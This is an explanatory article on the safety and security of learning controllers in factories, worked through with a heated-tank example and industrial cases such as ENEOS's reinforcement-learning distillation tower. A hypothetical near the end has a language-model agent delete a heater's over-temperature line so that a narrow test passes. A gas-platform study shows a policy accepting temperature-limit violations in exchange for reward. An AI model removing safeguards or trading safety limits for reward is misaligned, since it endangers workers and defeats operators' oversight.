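# Safety and security of self-learning control systems in manufacturing

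## What a self-learning factory control system is

A self-learning factory control system runs a physical process, such as heating, mixing or milling, with software that learns part of its behaviour from data. In a conventional plant, an engineer writes the rule that turns a temperature reading into a heater setting. A learning controller derives at least part of that rule from old records or from readings taken while the plant runs. Some of these systems also check themselves for faults and correct them with little human help.

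Such controllers belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The US standards agency NIST stresses in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that OT software acts directly on the physical world. An error in that software can injure people or pollute a river as well as cost money.

### The feedback loop

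Most factory control uses feedback loops. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, motor or heater. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats.

Take a tank of liquid with an electric heater, standing in a room at 20 °C. From one minute to the next its temperature follows

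T_next = T + 10u − 0.05(T − 20)

where T is the temperature now in °C, T_next the temperature a minute later, and u the heater power, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). Full power adds 10 degrees a minute. The last term is heat loss: each minute the tank gives up 5% of the difference between itself and the room.

The setpoint is 80 °C. At that temperature the tank loses 0.05 × 60 = 3 degrees a minute, so the heater must add 3 degrees a minute, which requires u = 0.3. With these values the equation gives 80 + 3 − 3 = 80, so the temperature stays constant. More generally, at constant power u, the tank settles at 20 + 200u, which is 220 °C at full power.

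Three boundaries lie above the setpoint. Normal control must not cross the operating limit of 90 °C. At the trip limit of 95 °C, an independent safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down. Harm begins at 100 °C. A fault can use up these margins in about three minutes. If the heater sticks at full power, the tank goes from 80 °C to 87 °C after one minute, 93.7 °C after two, 99.97 °C after three and 106 °C after four.

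Now suppose cold liquid enters and the temperature drops to 76 °C. If the power stays fixed at 0.3, which engineers call open-loop control, the tank warms by 0.2 °C in the first minute and takes about fourteen minutes to close half the gap. A feedback rule, u = 0.3 + 0.05(80 − T), immediately raises the power to 0.5. The tank then reaches 78.2 °C after one minute and is within half a degree of the setpoint after three. An engineer chose the 0.3 and the 0.05 in that rule, but a learning controller might estimate such numbers from data or replace the rule altogether.

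In a factory, a loop like this usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that an engineer can reprogram. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates many local controllers at one site, such as a refinery or a car plant, and sends them their setpoints. Operators monitor the process on screens and can change setpoints and controller parameters there. Loops are often nested, with the output of one becoming the setpoint of another. According to NIST, their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, and people cannot reliably keep up with the fast ones.

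### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which *What is the Purdue Model* credits to Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University in the early 1990s. It has six levels, numbered from the machinery upwards. The descriptions below follow *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, a guide from SANS, a security training institute (ICS stands for industrial control systems). The last column draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies.

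| Level | What sits there | Example in the tank's factory | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | The temperature probe and the heater | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that sets u each minute | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or process | The operator's screen for the heating line | Early signs of equipment trouble |
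| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 | Business network at the site | The office computer that schedules batches | Workflow planning, analysis of exported plant data |
| 5 | Company-wide network | The data centre that compares energy use between plants | The same as level 4 |

Williams and his colleagues did not design the model for security, but it is still used for that purpose, partly because it shows that the devices nearest the process have the most power over it and the fewest defences of their own, a pattern SANS points out. Specialists disagree about whether the model still fits. At a 2019 conference, the security specialist Brad Hegrat declared it essentially dead because OT and IT networks had merged. Joel Langill, arguing the other side, conceded the network architecture but defended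 the layering. ISA, the professional society for automation engineers, adds that the levels describe functions, not physical locations. On that reading, a data historian in a distant cloud data centre still belongs to level 3, and the model still describes what each system does, though no longer how the network is connected.

Learning software may not fit neatly into these levels. CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) sorts industrial AI agents into five grades of capability. Agents in the fourth grade would coordinate several processes, machines and information systems at once, so they would work across the levels, including the boundary between office and plant.

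### Safety and security

Safety means protecting people, equipment and surroundings from physical harm. Security means protecting data, software and commands from tampering, theft and loss of access. Either can fail without the other failing, as the tank example shows.

Safety and security can fail separately. Suppose the feedback rule runs without the independent safety system, and the temperature probe ages until it reads 25 degrees too low. The rule adds power to correct for the false reading, and the tank settles at about 103 °C, past the point where harm begins, while the operator's screen shows a normal-looking 78 °C. Safety has failed, although nobody has broken in or altered anything. If the probe is accurate but an intruder copies the recipe and the temperature log, security has failed even though the tank stays at 80 °C and nobody gets hurt.

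The two can also fail together. If the intruder raises the setpoint from 80 to 105 °C, the tank again ends up at 103 °C, because a setpoint 25 degrees too high has the same effect in the feedback rule as a probe reading 25 degrees too low. An operator therefore can't tell from the tank's temperature whether the cause was wear or an attack.

NIST acknowledges that protective measures can also interfere with each other. A password on the operator's screen slows down an intruder, but also an operator who has less than three minutes before a stuck heater pushes the tank past its trip limit.

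### The "self-" abilities and the autonomic loop

Manufacturing took the idea of machines that look after themselves from office computing. In 2001 IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. Its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", a name he took from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. Two IBM researchers, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), worked the idea out. They listed four abilities: self-configuration, self-optimisation, self-healing and self-protection. Five terms matter most in a factory:

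- Self-monitoring is continuous measurement of the system's own condition, for instance a log of how much power the tank needs to stay at 80 °C.
- Self-diagnosis traces a change in that log to a cause, such as a weak heater or a bad probe.
- Self-optimisation adjusts settings towards a goal, such as less electricity per batch.
- Self-healing repairs a fault or works around it, perhaps by switching to a spare probe.
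- Self-protection detects attacks and spreading failures and contains them. Rejecting a setpoint of 105 °C would count.

There are many related "self-" terms, and their meanings overlap. In *Self-X-based secure human-cyber-physical system (SSHCPS) for autonomous manufacturing*, Sadeqi Bajestani, Kim and colleagues collected 48 of them from the literature and merged them into 23 as the groundwork for a factory framework. Self-repairing still falls under both self-maintenance and self-healing, and they present the list as one possible arrangement. They report that self-optimisation and self-healing have advanced along with robotics and machine learning, but they found few working examples of self-security or of systems that explain their own actions. The capabilities of a product advertised as "self-healing, self-protecting" may therefore not be equally mature.

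Kephart and Chess built these abilities on one loop. A software manager oversees a system by repeating four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, which for the tank would hold the equation, the limits and the maintenance history.

Suppose the heater has lost a fifth of its strength, so it adds 8u degrees a minute instead of 10u. With the power at 0.3, the monitoring step measures 79.4 °C where the equation predicts 80. A minute later it measures 78.8 where the equation predicts 79.4. The analysis step finds the same shortfall of 0.6 degrees each time and attributes it to a weak heater. The planning step calculates that the weaker heater would need a power of u = 0.375 to hold 80 °C, and the execution step sends that value to the PLC.

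The analysis is the weak point, because a healthy heater with a probe whose reading falls by 0.6 degrees a minute would leave almost the same trace over the first few minutes. The automatic repair would then follow the same plan and heat a tank that needed no extra heat. At a constant 0.375, the tank's true temperature would climb towards 20 + 200 × 0.375 = 95 °C, the trip limit.

Kephart and Chess saw related dangers in their own proposal. People would still set the goals, and self-management would greatly magnify the consequences of any mistake in them. An attacker who altered those goals would gain far more leverage than by attacking an ordinary system. Kephart and Chess proposed handling a bad software upgrade by returning to the old version as soon as tests found errors. A factory can also restore old software, but doing so cannot save a batch that overheated in the meantime.

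### Degrees of autonomy

A controller's level of autonomy is a separate choice from its internal design. Most arrangements fall into one of four levels. At the advisory level, the software proposes a new setting and an operator decides whether to enter it. At the approval level, the software prepares the change and makes it once the operator agrees. At the supervised level, the software makes changes immediately while an operator watches and can interrupt. At the unsupervised level, the software makes changes with no operator watching, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

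*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses a similar scale for software security. It requires the person giving approval to see the evidence and its uncertainty, and to form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. An operator who accepts every prompt out of habit would not meet this requirement.

Human supervision can also be too slow. An operator who checks the tank every five minutes may find a stuck heater only after harm has begun. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice, and it recommends limiting AI control that has no person in the loop. That advice suits slow decisions, such as a new setpoint for the next batch. A person can't approve every move in a loop that cycles in milliseconds, so protection there has to come from limits that engineers set in advance.

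*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an agent's capabilities should not determine what it is permitted to do, and that it should have less freedom where its actions are hard to undo. The paper contrasts a coding agent, whose changes a team can reverse, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process, where the team cannot reverse the effects. It expects most real applications to stay at the lower three of its five levels, where people act themselves, approve the agent's actions, or supervise it with the power to interrupt and reverse them. Judged by how easily its actions can be undone, the tank's controller is a poor candidate for the two higher levels.

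The process industries measure autonomy differently. In *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer set out a scale from 0 to 5 for two associations of plant operators, WIB and NAMUR. The scale measures how often people have to step in. In their example, a chemical company starts at level 2, with conventional control and operators who intervene when necessary. It reaches level 3 with controllers that predict deviations, and level 4 once the software also handles start-up and shutdown. At level 5, the plant copes with failed instruments by itself, and its control loops adapt to changing conditions.

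Even highly automated plants need a good deal of human judgement. Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz write in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* that operators coordinate the automatic controls, answer alarms and deal with most abnormal events, often in a hurry and with incomplete information. A learning controller is likely to have the least data about these abnormal events.

### Frozen models and online learning

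Adaptive loops appear only at the top of the scale that Litjens and colleagues describe, so a plant could reach level 4 with software that never changes after installation. Autonomy and learning vary independently. A controller that runs without human supervision may use a fixed model, and a system that learns every minute may only give advice.

A frozen model has learned from data but no longer changes once it is installed. The small pre-trained models that CISA describes on modern PLCs are frozen unless someone updates them. Engineers can test a frozen model and know that the same model will be running next month. But process plants run for decades, and Borghesan and colleagues note that wear and constant modification force engineers to keep adapting the automation. Gradual change in the plant, a sensor or the model itself is called drift when it makes earlier learning less accurate. If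 the tank's heater loses a fifth of its strength and a frozen model keeps setting u = 0.3, the tank settles at 68 °C instead of 80 °C.

Online learning continues while the controller runs the plant. It could revise the heater's figure from 10 to 8 within minutes and bring the tank back to its setpoint. But the controller running on Friday is then no longer the one that engineers tested on Monday, and bad readings from a slipping probe can make it learn incorrectly. The problem is worse when one plant has several learners. Kephart and Chess warned that learners adapting to each other are not guaranteed to stabilize, and that researchers had already seen instability in such systems. Two learning controllers that share one steam supply could end up continually reacting to each other's adjustments.

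In a common compromise between the two, engineers retrain a copy of the model away from the plant, test it, and install it as a new frozen model. *Industrial Agentic AI* reserves its highest grade for agents that evolve on their own, but calls for validation procedures and human governance even at that grade. If every change has to pass validation before it takes effect, a self-evolving agent is close to a series of frozen models.

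## Where learning enters the control loop

The harm a learning controller can do depends on what its output can change, whether or not it is still learning. In the tank example, learned software could suggest a heater power to the operator, or it could set the power itself every minute. The table lists six places where learning can enter the control loop, ordered roughly from least to most authority. The speeds are typical and vary between plants.

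| Place of the learning | What goes in | What comes out | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to operators | Sensor readings and past records | A suggested setting on a screen | As fast as a person reads and enters it, usually minutes |
| Tuning an ordinary controller | A record of how well the loop has held its setpoint | New numbers for the control rule, such as the tank's 0.05 | Minutes to days |
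| Moving setpoints within bounds | Readings from several loops | Small changes to their setpoints | Seconds to minutes |
| A learned plant model in predictive control | Current readings and possible commands | Predictions, from which the controller picks a command | Every control cycle |
| Direct command of actuators | Current readings | A valve position or heater power | Every control cycle |
| A language-model agent that edits control logic | A written request and the existing program | New program code | Minutes per edit, after which the code runs in every cycle |

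The control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) uses a coarser, three-step scale: software that proposes setpoints, software that enters them, and software that moves the valves directly. The finer division into six places is useful because a mistake spreads differently from each one.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, can serve at several of these places. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) explains its four basic terms for control engineers. The state is what the software knows about the process, mostly sensor readings. The action is the command it issues. The reward is a score that follows each action, and the policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Training starts with a poor policy and adjusts it over repeated trials to collect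 more reward.

For the tank, the state is the temperature T and the action is the heater power u. An engineer might score each minute with

r = −(T_next − 80)² − 4u − P

where P is 1,000 if the tank ends the minute above its operating limit of 90 °C, and 0 otherwise. The first term punishes distance from the setpoint, the second punishes the use of electricity, and the third punishes crossing the limit.

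Suppose the tank is at 76 °C. Full power heats it to 83.2 °C and gives a reward of −14.2. A power of 0.3 barely warms it and gives −15.6. A power of 0.68 brings it to exactly 80 °C and gives −2.7, so after enough trials the policy will output a power close to 0.68 at this temperature.

A command can have good immediate results but cause trouble later, so training maximises a weighted sum of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and one-minute steps, a reward one hour away counts a little over half as much as an immediate one.

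In a statement published by Yokogawa (2023), the robotics professor Takamitsu Matsubara calls the design of the reward the key to the whole method. In the tank example, if the engineer writes 4,000u instead of 4u in the reward, the software learns to hold the tank at 70 °C. That temperature earns the most reward under the formula as written, because the saved electricity outweighs ten degrees of error.

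The penalty P has a weakness too, because a policy will still take a penalized action whenever the reward outweighs the penalty. The software also learns about the penalty by incurring it, which does no damage in a simulator but could on a real tank.

### Advice and tuning

Software that only gives advice can cause harm only if an operator acts on it. METI, Japan's industry ministry, describes such a system at JFE Steel's coke plant in Chiba, which had about eight combustion-related accidents a year. JFE fitted 136 wireless temperature sensors and trained a model to predict oven temperatures and recommend a gas supply, which the oven managers then assessed. The company expected manual temperature measurements to fall from 20,000 a month to 1,000. This reduction spares people hot and dangerous work, but it also removes most of the readings that oven managers could use to check the advice independently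 of the model's sensors.

Advice is probably the most common use of the six. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi said that the vast majority of industrial AI analysed data to support human decisions. His colleague Karthik Gopalakrishnan said in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that vendors began to offer learned software that acts on the process directly only after plants had grown comfortable with recommendations.

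Learned software can go a step further and tune the controller. Most factory loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a rule that responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The software can adjust the strength of each response while the rule still controls the process. Electronic Design counts this among the most practical industrial uses of reinforcement learning, partly because it preserves a plant's existing safety certifications.

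The tank's feedback rule, u = 0.3 + 0.05(80 − T), has one such strength, the 0.05, which we call k. Each minute, the rule multiplies the tank's distance from 80 °C by 0.95 − 10k. With k = 0.05 that factor is 0.45, so more than half the error disappears every minute. With k = 0.2 it is −1.05, so each correction overshoots by slightly more than the error it was correcting. The swings stop growing only because heater power can't go below zero. The temperature ends up swinging between about 78.5 and 81.6 °C while the heater alternates between off and 60% power. That wears out the heater and may spoil the product, but the tank stays well below its operating limit.

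A negative k would be far worse, since the rule would then heat a tank that is already too hot. Engineers who allow automatic tuning therefore need to set the range of k beforehand.

### Setpoints within bounds

Learned software may also adjust a controller's setpoint instead of its control rule. If it can shift the tank's setpoint only between 78 and 82 °C, the worst it can do is hold the tank at the wrong end of that range. This limit is strong protection for a single loop, but it is weaker when many loops affect each other, as a simulation of an offshore gas platform showed.

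*Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) modelled several groups of compressors that share pipes. Ordinary controllers ran the valves and protected the compressors against surge, a violent reversal of flow. The learned policy read 28 values and made small, bounded changes to four pressure setpoints and one flow setpoint. Its reward favoured steady pressures and export flow, and fell when gas left a compressor too hot. Training took 77.5 minutes on a workstation and covered less than 17 hours of simulated operation.

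Torraca Neto and colleagues then suddenly raised the incoming flow by 20 kg a second. The learned policy reduced the total tracking error (the accumulated distance from the targets) by about 54% compared with fixed setpoints. Its error was within 4–5% of that of a predictive controller that needed about 55 times as much computing time. But it broke the temperature limits 80–90% more often than the predictive controller, and the violations were about 40% larger in total. It also did worse on temperature than the fixed setpoints.

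The bounds did not prevent this because they applied only to pressures and a flow. Temperature appeared only as a penalty in the reward, and the policy incurred that penalty in exchange for faster corrections. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that a real platform would need hard limits or a shield that corrects actions before they reach the plant, as a safety filter does.

The test used a simplified model without sensor noise or ageing equipment. Each training run covered 300 seconds, but the disturbance came 400 seconds into the test, so the policy may have had little training on anything like it. That could have exaggerated the temperature problem, though a real platform will also produce events that no training run contained.

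This arrangement has fewer measured results from working plants than its popularity would suggest. According to Electronic Design, most real installations of reinforcement learning combine it with conventional control. These hybrids include systems that use learning to tune controllers or change setpoints.

### A learned model inside predictive control

In predictive control, the controller predicts the effects of several possible series of commands, rejects those that would break a limit, and applies the first command of the best remaining series. It repeats this every cycle with fresh readings. Engineers traditionally build the prediction model from physics or from tests on the plant, but software can also learn it from operating records.

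A controller that checks its predictions against a temperature limit can still exceed that limit if its learned model is wrong. Suppose the tank's model learned from records made while the heater was weak, so it predicts that full power adds 8 degrees a minute. A technician has since fitted a new heater that adds 10. The tank is at 85 °C and a recipe calls for 89 °C, one degree below the operating limit. The controller calculates that a power of 0.906 will bring the tank to 89 °C, but the tank reaches 90.8 °C. The controller can correct most of the error after the next reading, but by then the tank has already exceeded the limit.

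The oil company ENEOS and the AI developer Preferred Networks built a system of roughly this kind for the Kawasaki refinery. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes an early design. A model learns from past records to predict product properties and flows, the software calculates the best operating values, and the plant applies them without operator intervention.

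As precautions, the design required the software's output to stay within a safe operating range and required the software to give a warning when conditions lay outside its training data. The warning would not help with the tank's new heater, because 85 °C and a power of 0.9 are both in the training data and only the relation between them has changed.

Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the system has run a crude oil distillation unit continuously since January 2024. It tracks 24 key factors on a unit with as many as 930 sensors, and adjusts 13 valves at once. The developers describe the result as more stable and efficient than manual operation, but give no percentage. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists a second unit at the refinery, which extracts butadiene, as also in regular operation.

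### Direct command: the ENEOS Materials tower

The best-documented case of reinforcement learning controlling valves directly comes from ENEOS Materials, another company in the same group. The company makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi, in a plant that belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. One distillation tower there purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.

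Much of the process already ran automatically, but operators controlled this tower by hand. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the need for fresh steam. PID control had not solved the problem, and neither had advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to send setpoints to PID loops. Sudden weather changes were one reason.

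Yokogawa proposed factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its main attraction is that it needs few trials, about 30 according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by the Yokogawa executive Kenji Hasegawa. Conventional reinforcement learning needs many more, and PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) points out that every trial on a real process carries risk and cost. Even 30 trials would have been too many on a working tower, so the project team built a simulator of the tower and trained the controller on that.

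Engineers then ran the trained controller on past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it would have responded to problems. They repeated the check with live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they returned it to training.

For the next six months the controller only recommended valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted into the plant's control system by hand. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that this long period reduced the risk and helped operators to trust the model. But it could not fully test how the controller would respond to its own mistakes, because an operator who rejects a bad setting prevents it from taking effect.

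Direct control began on 17 January 2022. Fixed rules limited what the controller could do. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could switch the AI off and return to normal control at any time. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. A mistake could move the two valves only as far as the rules allowed. That might have been enough to spoil the product or upset the tower, but it should not have been enough to disable the protection around the tower.

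The controller ran the tower for 35 consecutive days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The companies had set 30 days as the minimum for success, and the run ended on 21 February because of scheduled maintenance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since grown comfortable with it.

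The controller resumed operation after the maintenance shutdown and, over the following year, handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Plant staff say it keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. When Sakura described it in 2026, it had been in routine use for more than four years, and he attributed no problems to the model.

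The best-known result is a 40% cut, compared with manual control, in the steam used to maintain the tower's liquid level. The figure does not cover the whole plant's steam use. It also does not show how much a better conventional controller would have saved, although the plant had tried and failed to automate these valves by conventional means. All the performance figures come from ENEOS Materials and from Yokogawa, which sells the system and sponsored the Control Global article. Four years of continued use is stronger evidence of the controller's value than the reported saving, because the plant could have switched it off at any time.

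Other plants have followed. Several FKDPP controllers work together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where they directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Initial results showed that the plant used 10–15% less steam and 10–15% less amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases. Oil Review Middle East's *Yokogawa deploys autonomous control AI agents at Aramco facility* reports that electricity use also fell by around 5%. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures. In a smaller trial at a Japanese craft brewery, Gopalakrishnan says, the same method shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240.

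Direct command nevertheless seems to be rare. In early 2022 Yokogawa surveyed the field and found no other AI that directly moved the valves of a chemical plant. Four years later, the list of known cases is still short (Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili), though some companies may not disclose their projects. Gopalakrishnan says a project usually takes one to two years, mostly because of testing. Electronic Design still considers it "rarely acceptable" for learned software to drive actuators alone where safety is critical. The Yokkaichi controller is consistent with that view, since it always ran with protection around it.

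### Does the controller learn on the plant?

The Yokkaichi controller appears to use a fixed model that engineers occasionally replace, although Electronic Design describes reinforcement learning as a method that continuously updates the control policy. METI says the controller's trial-and-error learning took place on a simulator because such experiments would be difficult on the real plant. Gopalakrishnan says Yokogawa trains its models on a separate system and then installs them. Staff at Yokkaichi talk about building a new model and going back to the current one if the new one performs poorly. None of the companies' accounts mentions a policy that changes while it runs the tower.

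Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model was replaced after the 2022 shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during that shutdown. It later wrote that a new, more stable version began work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway. The difference matters because the old model working on the modified plant would show that it can tolerate change, while a successful new version shows that the engineers can retrain and replace it well.

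The same algorithm has also learned on real equipment at Yokogawa's Komagane sensor factory. *Case Study*, by Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, describes how Yokogawa used it to control heating, cooling and humidity in the factory's clean rooms. During a planned production stop in 2020, engineers let the software experiment with the equipment. After about 20 trials it could control the air well enough for production, and it kept refining its model over the following months. Gas consumption fell by 3.6%. Yokogawa had deliberately chosen a modest application with little safety risk, far less than in a distillation tower full of flammable liquid. A large clean room also changes temperature slowly, which leaves time to correct a bad experiment.

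*Toward an Automated Learning Control Architecture for Cyber-Physical Manufacturing Systems* (Kovalenko, Moyne and colleagues, 2022) treats permission to act and permission to learn as separate settings, each of which a supervisor can grant or withdraw. The Yokkaichi controller has permission to act but not to learn, while Komagane's software had both.

Kovalenko and colleagues also distinguish learning within established bounds from learning that crosses or widens them. If the tank's software refines its estimate of the heater's strength while the temperature stays between 78 and 82 °C, it learns within bounds. If it tries 91 °C, it explores beyond them, and under the paper's proposal it would first need a human expert or a supervising program to agree. The paper sets out a vision with example cases, so it does not show how often factories allow either kind of learning. Electronic Design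 describes "limited online learning" after extensive testing as part of normal practice, and Komagane is a rare example with a published result.

### Language-model agents that change control logic

A language model can write the control program itself. An engineer describes a change in ordinary words, the model drafts the code, and an agent built around the model may also test the code and load it into the PLC. Once loaded, the code runs in every control cycle, although the model is far too slow to act that often in a fast loop.

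Suppose an operator complains that the tank's heater keeps cutting out during warm-up and asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds a line that sets the power to zero above 90 °C and deletes it. The new program passes a test in which the tank warms from 20 to 80 °C, because the test never reaches the temperature at which the deleted line would have acted. The fault stays hidden until something else pushes the temperature above 90 °C, perhaps weeks later. A learned policy that commands one heater can only choose a bad power for that heater, but an agent that can edit the program can remove the heater's limit or change how the PLC controls other equipment. The independent safety system would still shut the tank down at 95 °C, provided the agent has no access to it.

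An engineer can read program code, but not most learned policies. The change to the tank's program is a single deleted line, and a reviewer comparing the old and new versions would probably notice it. That protection disappears if the agent can load code without review or produces more changes than anyone has time to read.

The word "agent" makes it hard to judge how common language-model agents are in plant control. Gopalakrishnan calls the Fadhili project "agentic AI", but the agents that move its valves are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models. The systems at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki don't rely on language models for control either. CISA advises against using language models to make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). Language-model agents that change the logic of a running plant have no published record comparable to the four years at Yokkaichi, so the evidence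 for giving them that authority still comes mostly from their performance outside the plant.

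## How a learning controller fails without an attacker

A learning controller can fail even if its code has no bugs, its sensors work and nobody has tampered with it. The cause may be the data it learned from, the goal engineers gave it, or a change to the plant since it learned. Online learning adds another risk, because the controller's parameters can go wrong while the plant appears to run perfectly.

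### Learning from a tank that never changes

Suppose a controller has the right form of the tank equation but must learn the heater strength a, which is really 10 degrees per minute, and the heat-loss rate b, which is really 0.05. The tank has stood at 80 °C for days with the power at 0.3. Heating and heat loss balance, so every reading gives the same equation, 0.3a = 60b.

That equation fixes the ratio of a to b at 200 but not either number. The pairs (10, 0.05) and (5, 0.025) both fit the readings perfectly, though the second would describe a tank full of some liquid that needs twice as much heat for each degree. Another month of readings at 80 °C would not help to choose between them.

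The choice matters once an operator asks for 83 °C in one minute. With the correct pair, the controller solves 80 + 10u − 3 = 83 and sets u = 0.6. With the second pair, it solves 80 + 5u − 1.5 = 83 and sets u = 0.9. The real tank then heats to 80 + 9 − 3 = 86 °C, a rise of 6 °C instead of the 3 °C the operator wanted.

Engineers call data "persistently exciting" if they vary enough to rule out such mistakes. For the tank, write each minute's conditions as w = (u, −(T − 20)) and the two estimates as θ = (a, b), so that the predicted change in temperature is w·θ. The data are persistently exciting if there is a window of N minutes and a number δ above zero such that, in every window of that length and for every direction v of length 1,

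Σ (w·v)² ≥ δ.

This condition means that any error in the estimates affects a prediction within N minutes. The steady tank fails it because w is always (0.3, −60), and its product with (200, 1) is 0.3 × 200 − 60 = 0. The estimates can therefore move any distance in the direction (200, 1) without changing any prediction at 80 °C.

An engineer can fix this by disturbing the tank on purpose. If the power alternates between 0.25 and 0.35 each minute, the temperature moves about a quarter of a degree to either side of 80 °C. The two pairs then give predictions that differ by about a quarter of a degree every minute, which a good probe can detect. The disturbance makes the product slightly less steady, which some processes can't tolerate.

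### Bursting

Small disturbances in a steady plant can make the controller's parameter estimates drift in a direction that the plant's data do not constrain. Anderson (1985) analysed the resulting "bursting" in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*. The plant runs quietly for a long time, then its variables suddenly swing and settle down again.

In the tank example, the burst produces the data that ends it. While the temperature stays at 80 °C, the estimates of (a, b) slide from (10, 0.05) to (5, 0.025). When the operator then asks for 83 °C, the controller applies a power of 0.9 and the tank jumps to 86 °C. This 6-degree rise gives the equation 0.9a − 60b = 6, which combined with 0.3a = 60b yields a = 10 and b = 0.05. The controller now works properly, and an engineer who inspects it after the burst will find correct estimates. But once the tank settles,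 the slide can start again.

A very small disturbance can start the slide. Suppose the power varies by 0.01 around 0.3, which should move the temperature by 0.1 °C a minute. If an outside disturbance of 0.05 °C cancels half of each movement, the readings fit a heater strength of 5 instead of 10. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) used a construction of this kind to prove that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts in a wide class of learning algorithms, unless something guarantees informative data. The size of the worst burst depends on how wide a range of values the algorithm may learn and how large the plant's signals are. It does not shrink to zero along with the disturbance, so a better sensor does not remove the problem.

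Tsakalis attributes bursts to the goal of fitting recent data, regardless of the formula used. On that view, engineers can't avoid bursts just by choosing a different estimation method. The proof concerns the worst case, in which an outside disturbance lines up closely with the heater power. This would rarely happen by chance, but feedback makes it more likely because the controller changes the power in response to disturbances.

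Bursts are also easy to miss in a performance report. A tank that is 3 °C too hot for one minute a day, and exactly on target otherwise, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.08 °C. Tsakalis notes that guarantees for adaptive controllers typically cover averages like this one and provide little information about peaks. Espana and Praly (1993) connect the study of bursts with chaos theory, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. If a plant's bursts behave like that, one test run without a burst is weak evidence that the next will be free of them.

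### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive control algorithms were stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's structure exactly, but not the values of its parameters. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that these algorithms can become unstable when the assumed structure is slightly wrong.

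The main part of the simulated plant is 2/(s + 1), in control engineers' notation for processes that respond over time. A constant input of 1 eventually produces an output of 2, and the output gets about 63% of the way there in the first second. The controller's design leaves out a second part of the plant, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which reacts about fifteen times as fast and does not change the final output. Every physical plant has unmodelled dynamics like these. In the tank, an example might be the few seconds the heating element takes to warm up before it heats the liquid.

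The controller sets its command with the rule u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the setpoint and y is the measured output. A reference model supplies the output the designer wants, and the tracking error is the difference between y and that output. The algorithm continuously adjusts k_r at a rate proportional to the tracking error times r, and k_y at a rate proportional to the tracking error times y.

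Rohrs and colleagues held the setpoint at 2 and added a small wave, 0.5 sin 8t, to the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but k_y kept drifting, and after several hundred seconds of simulated time the system became unstable.

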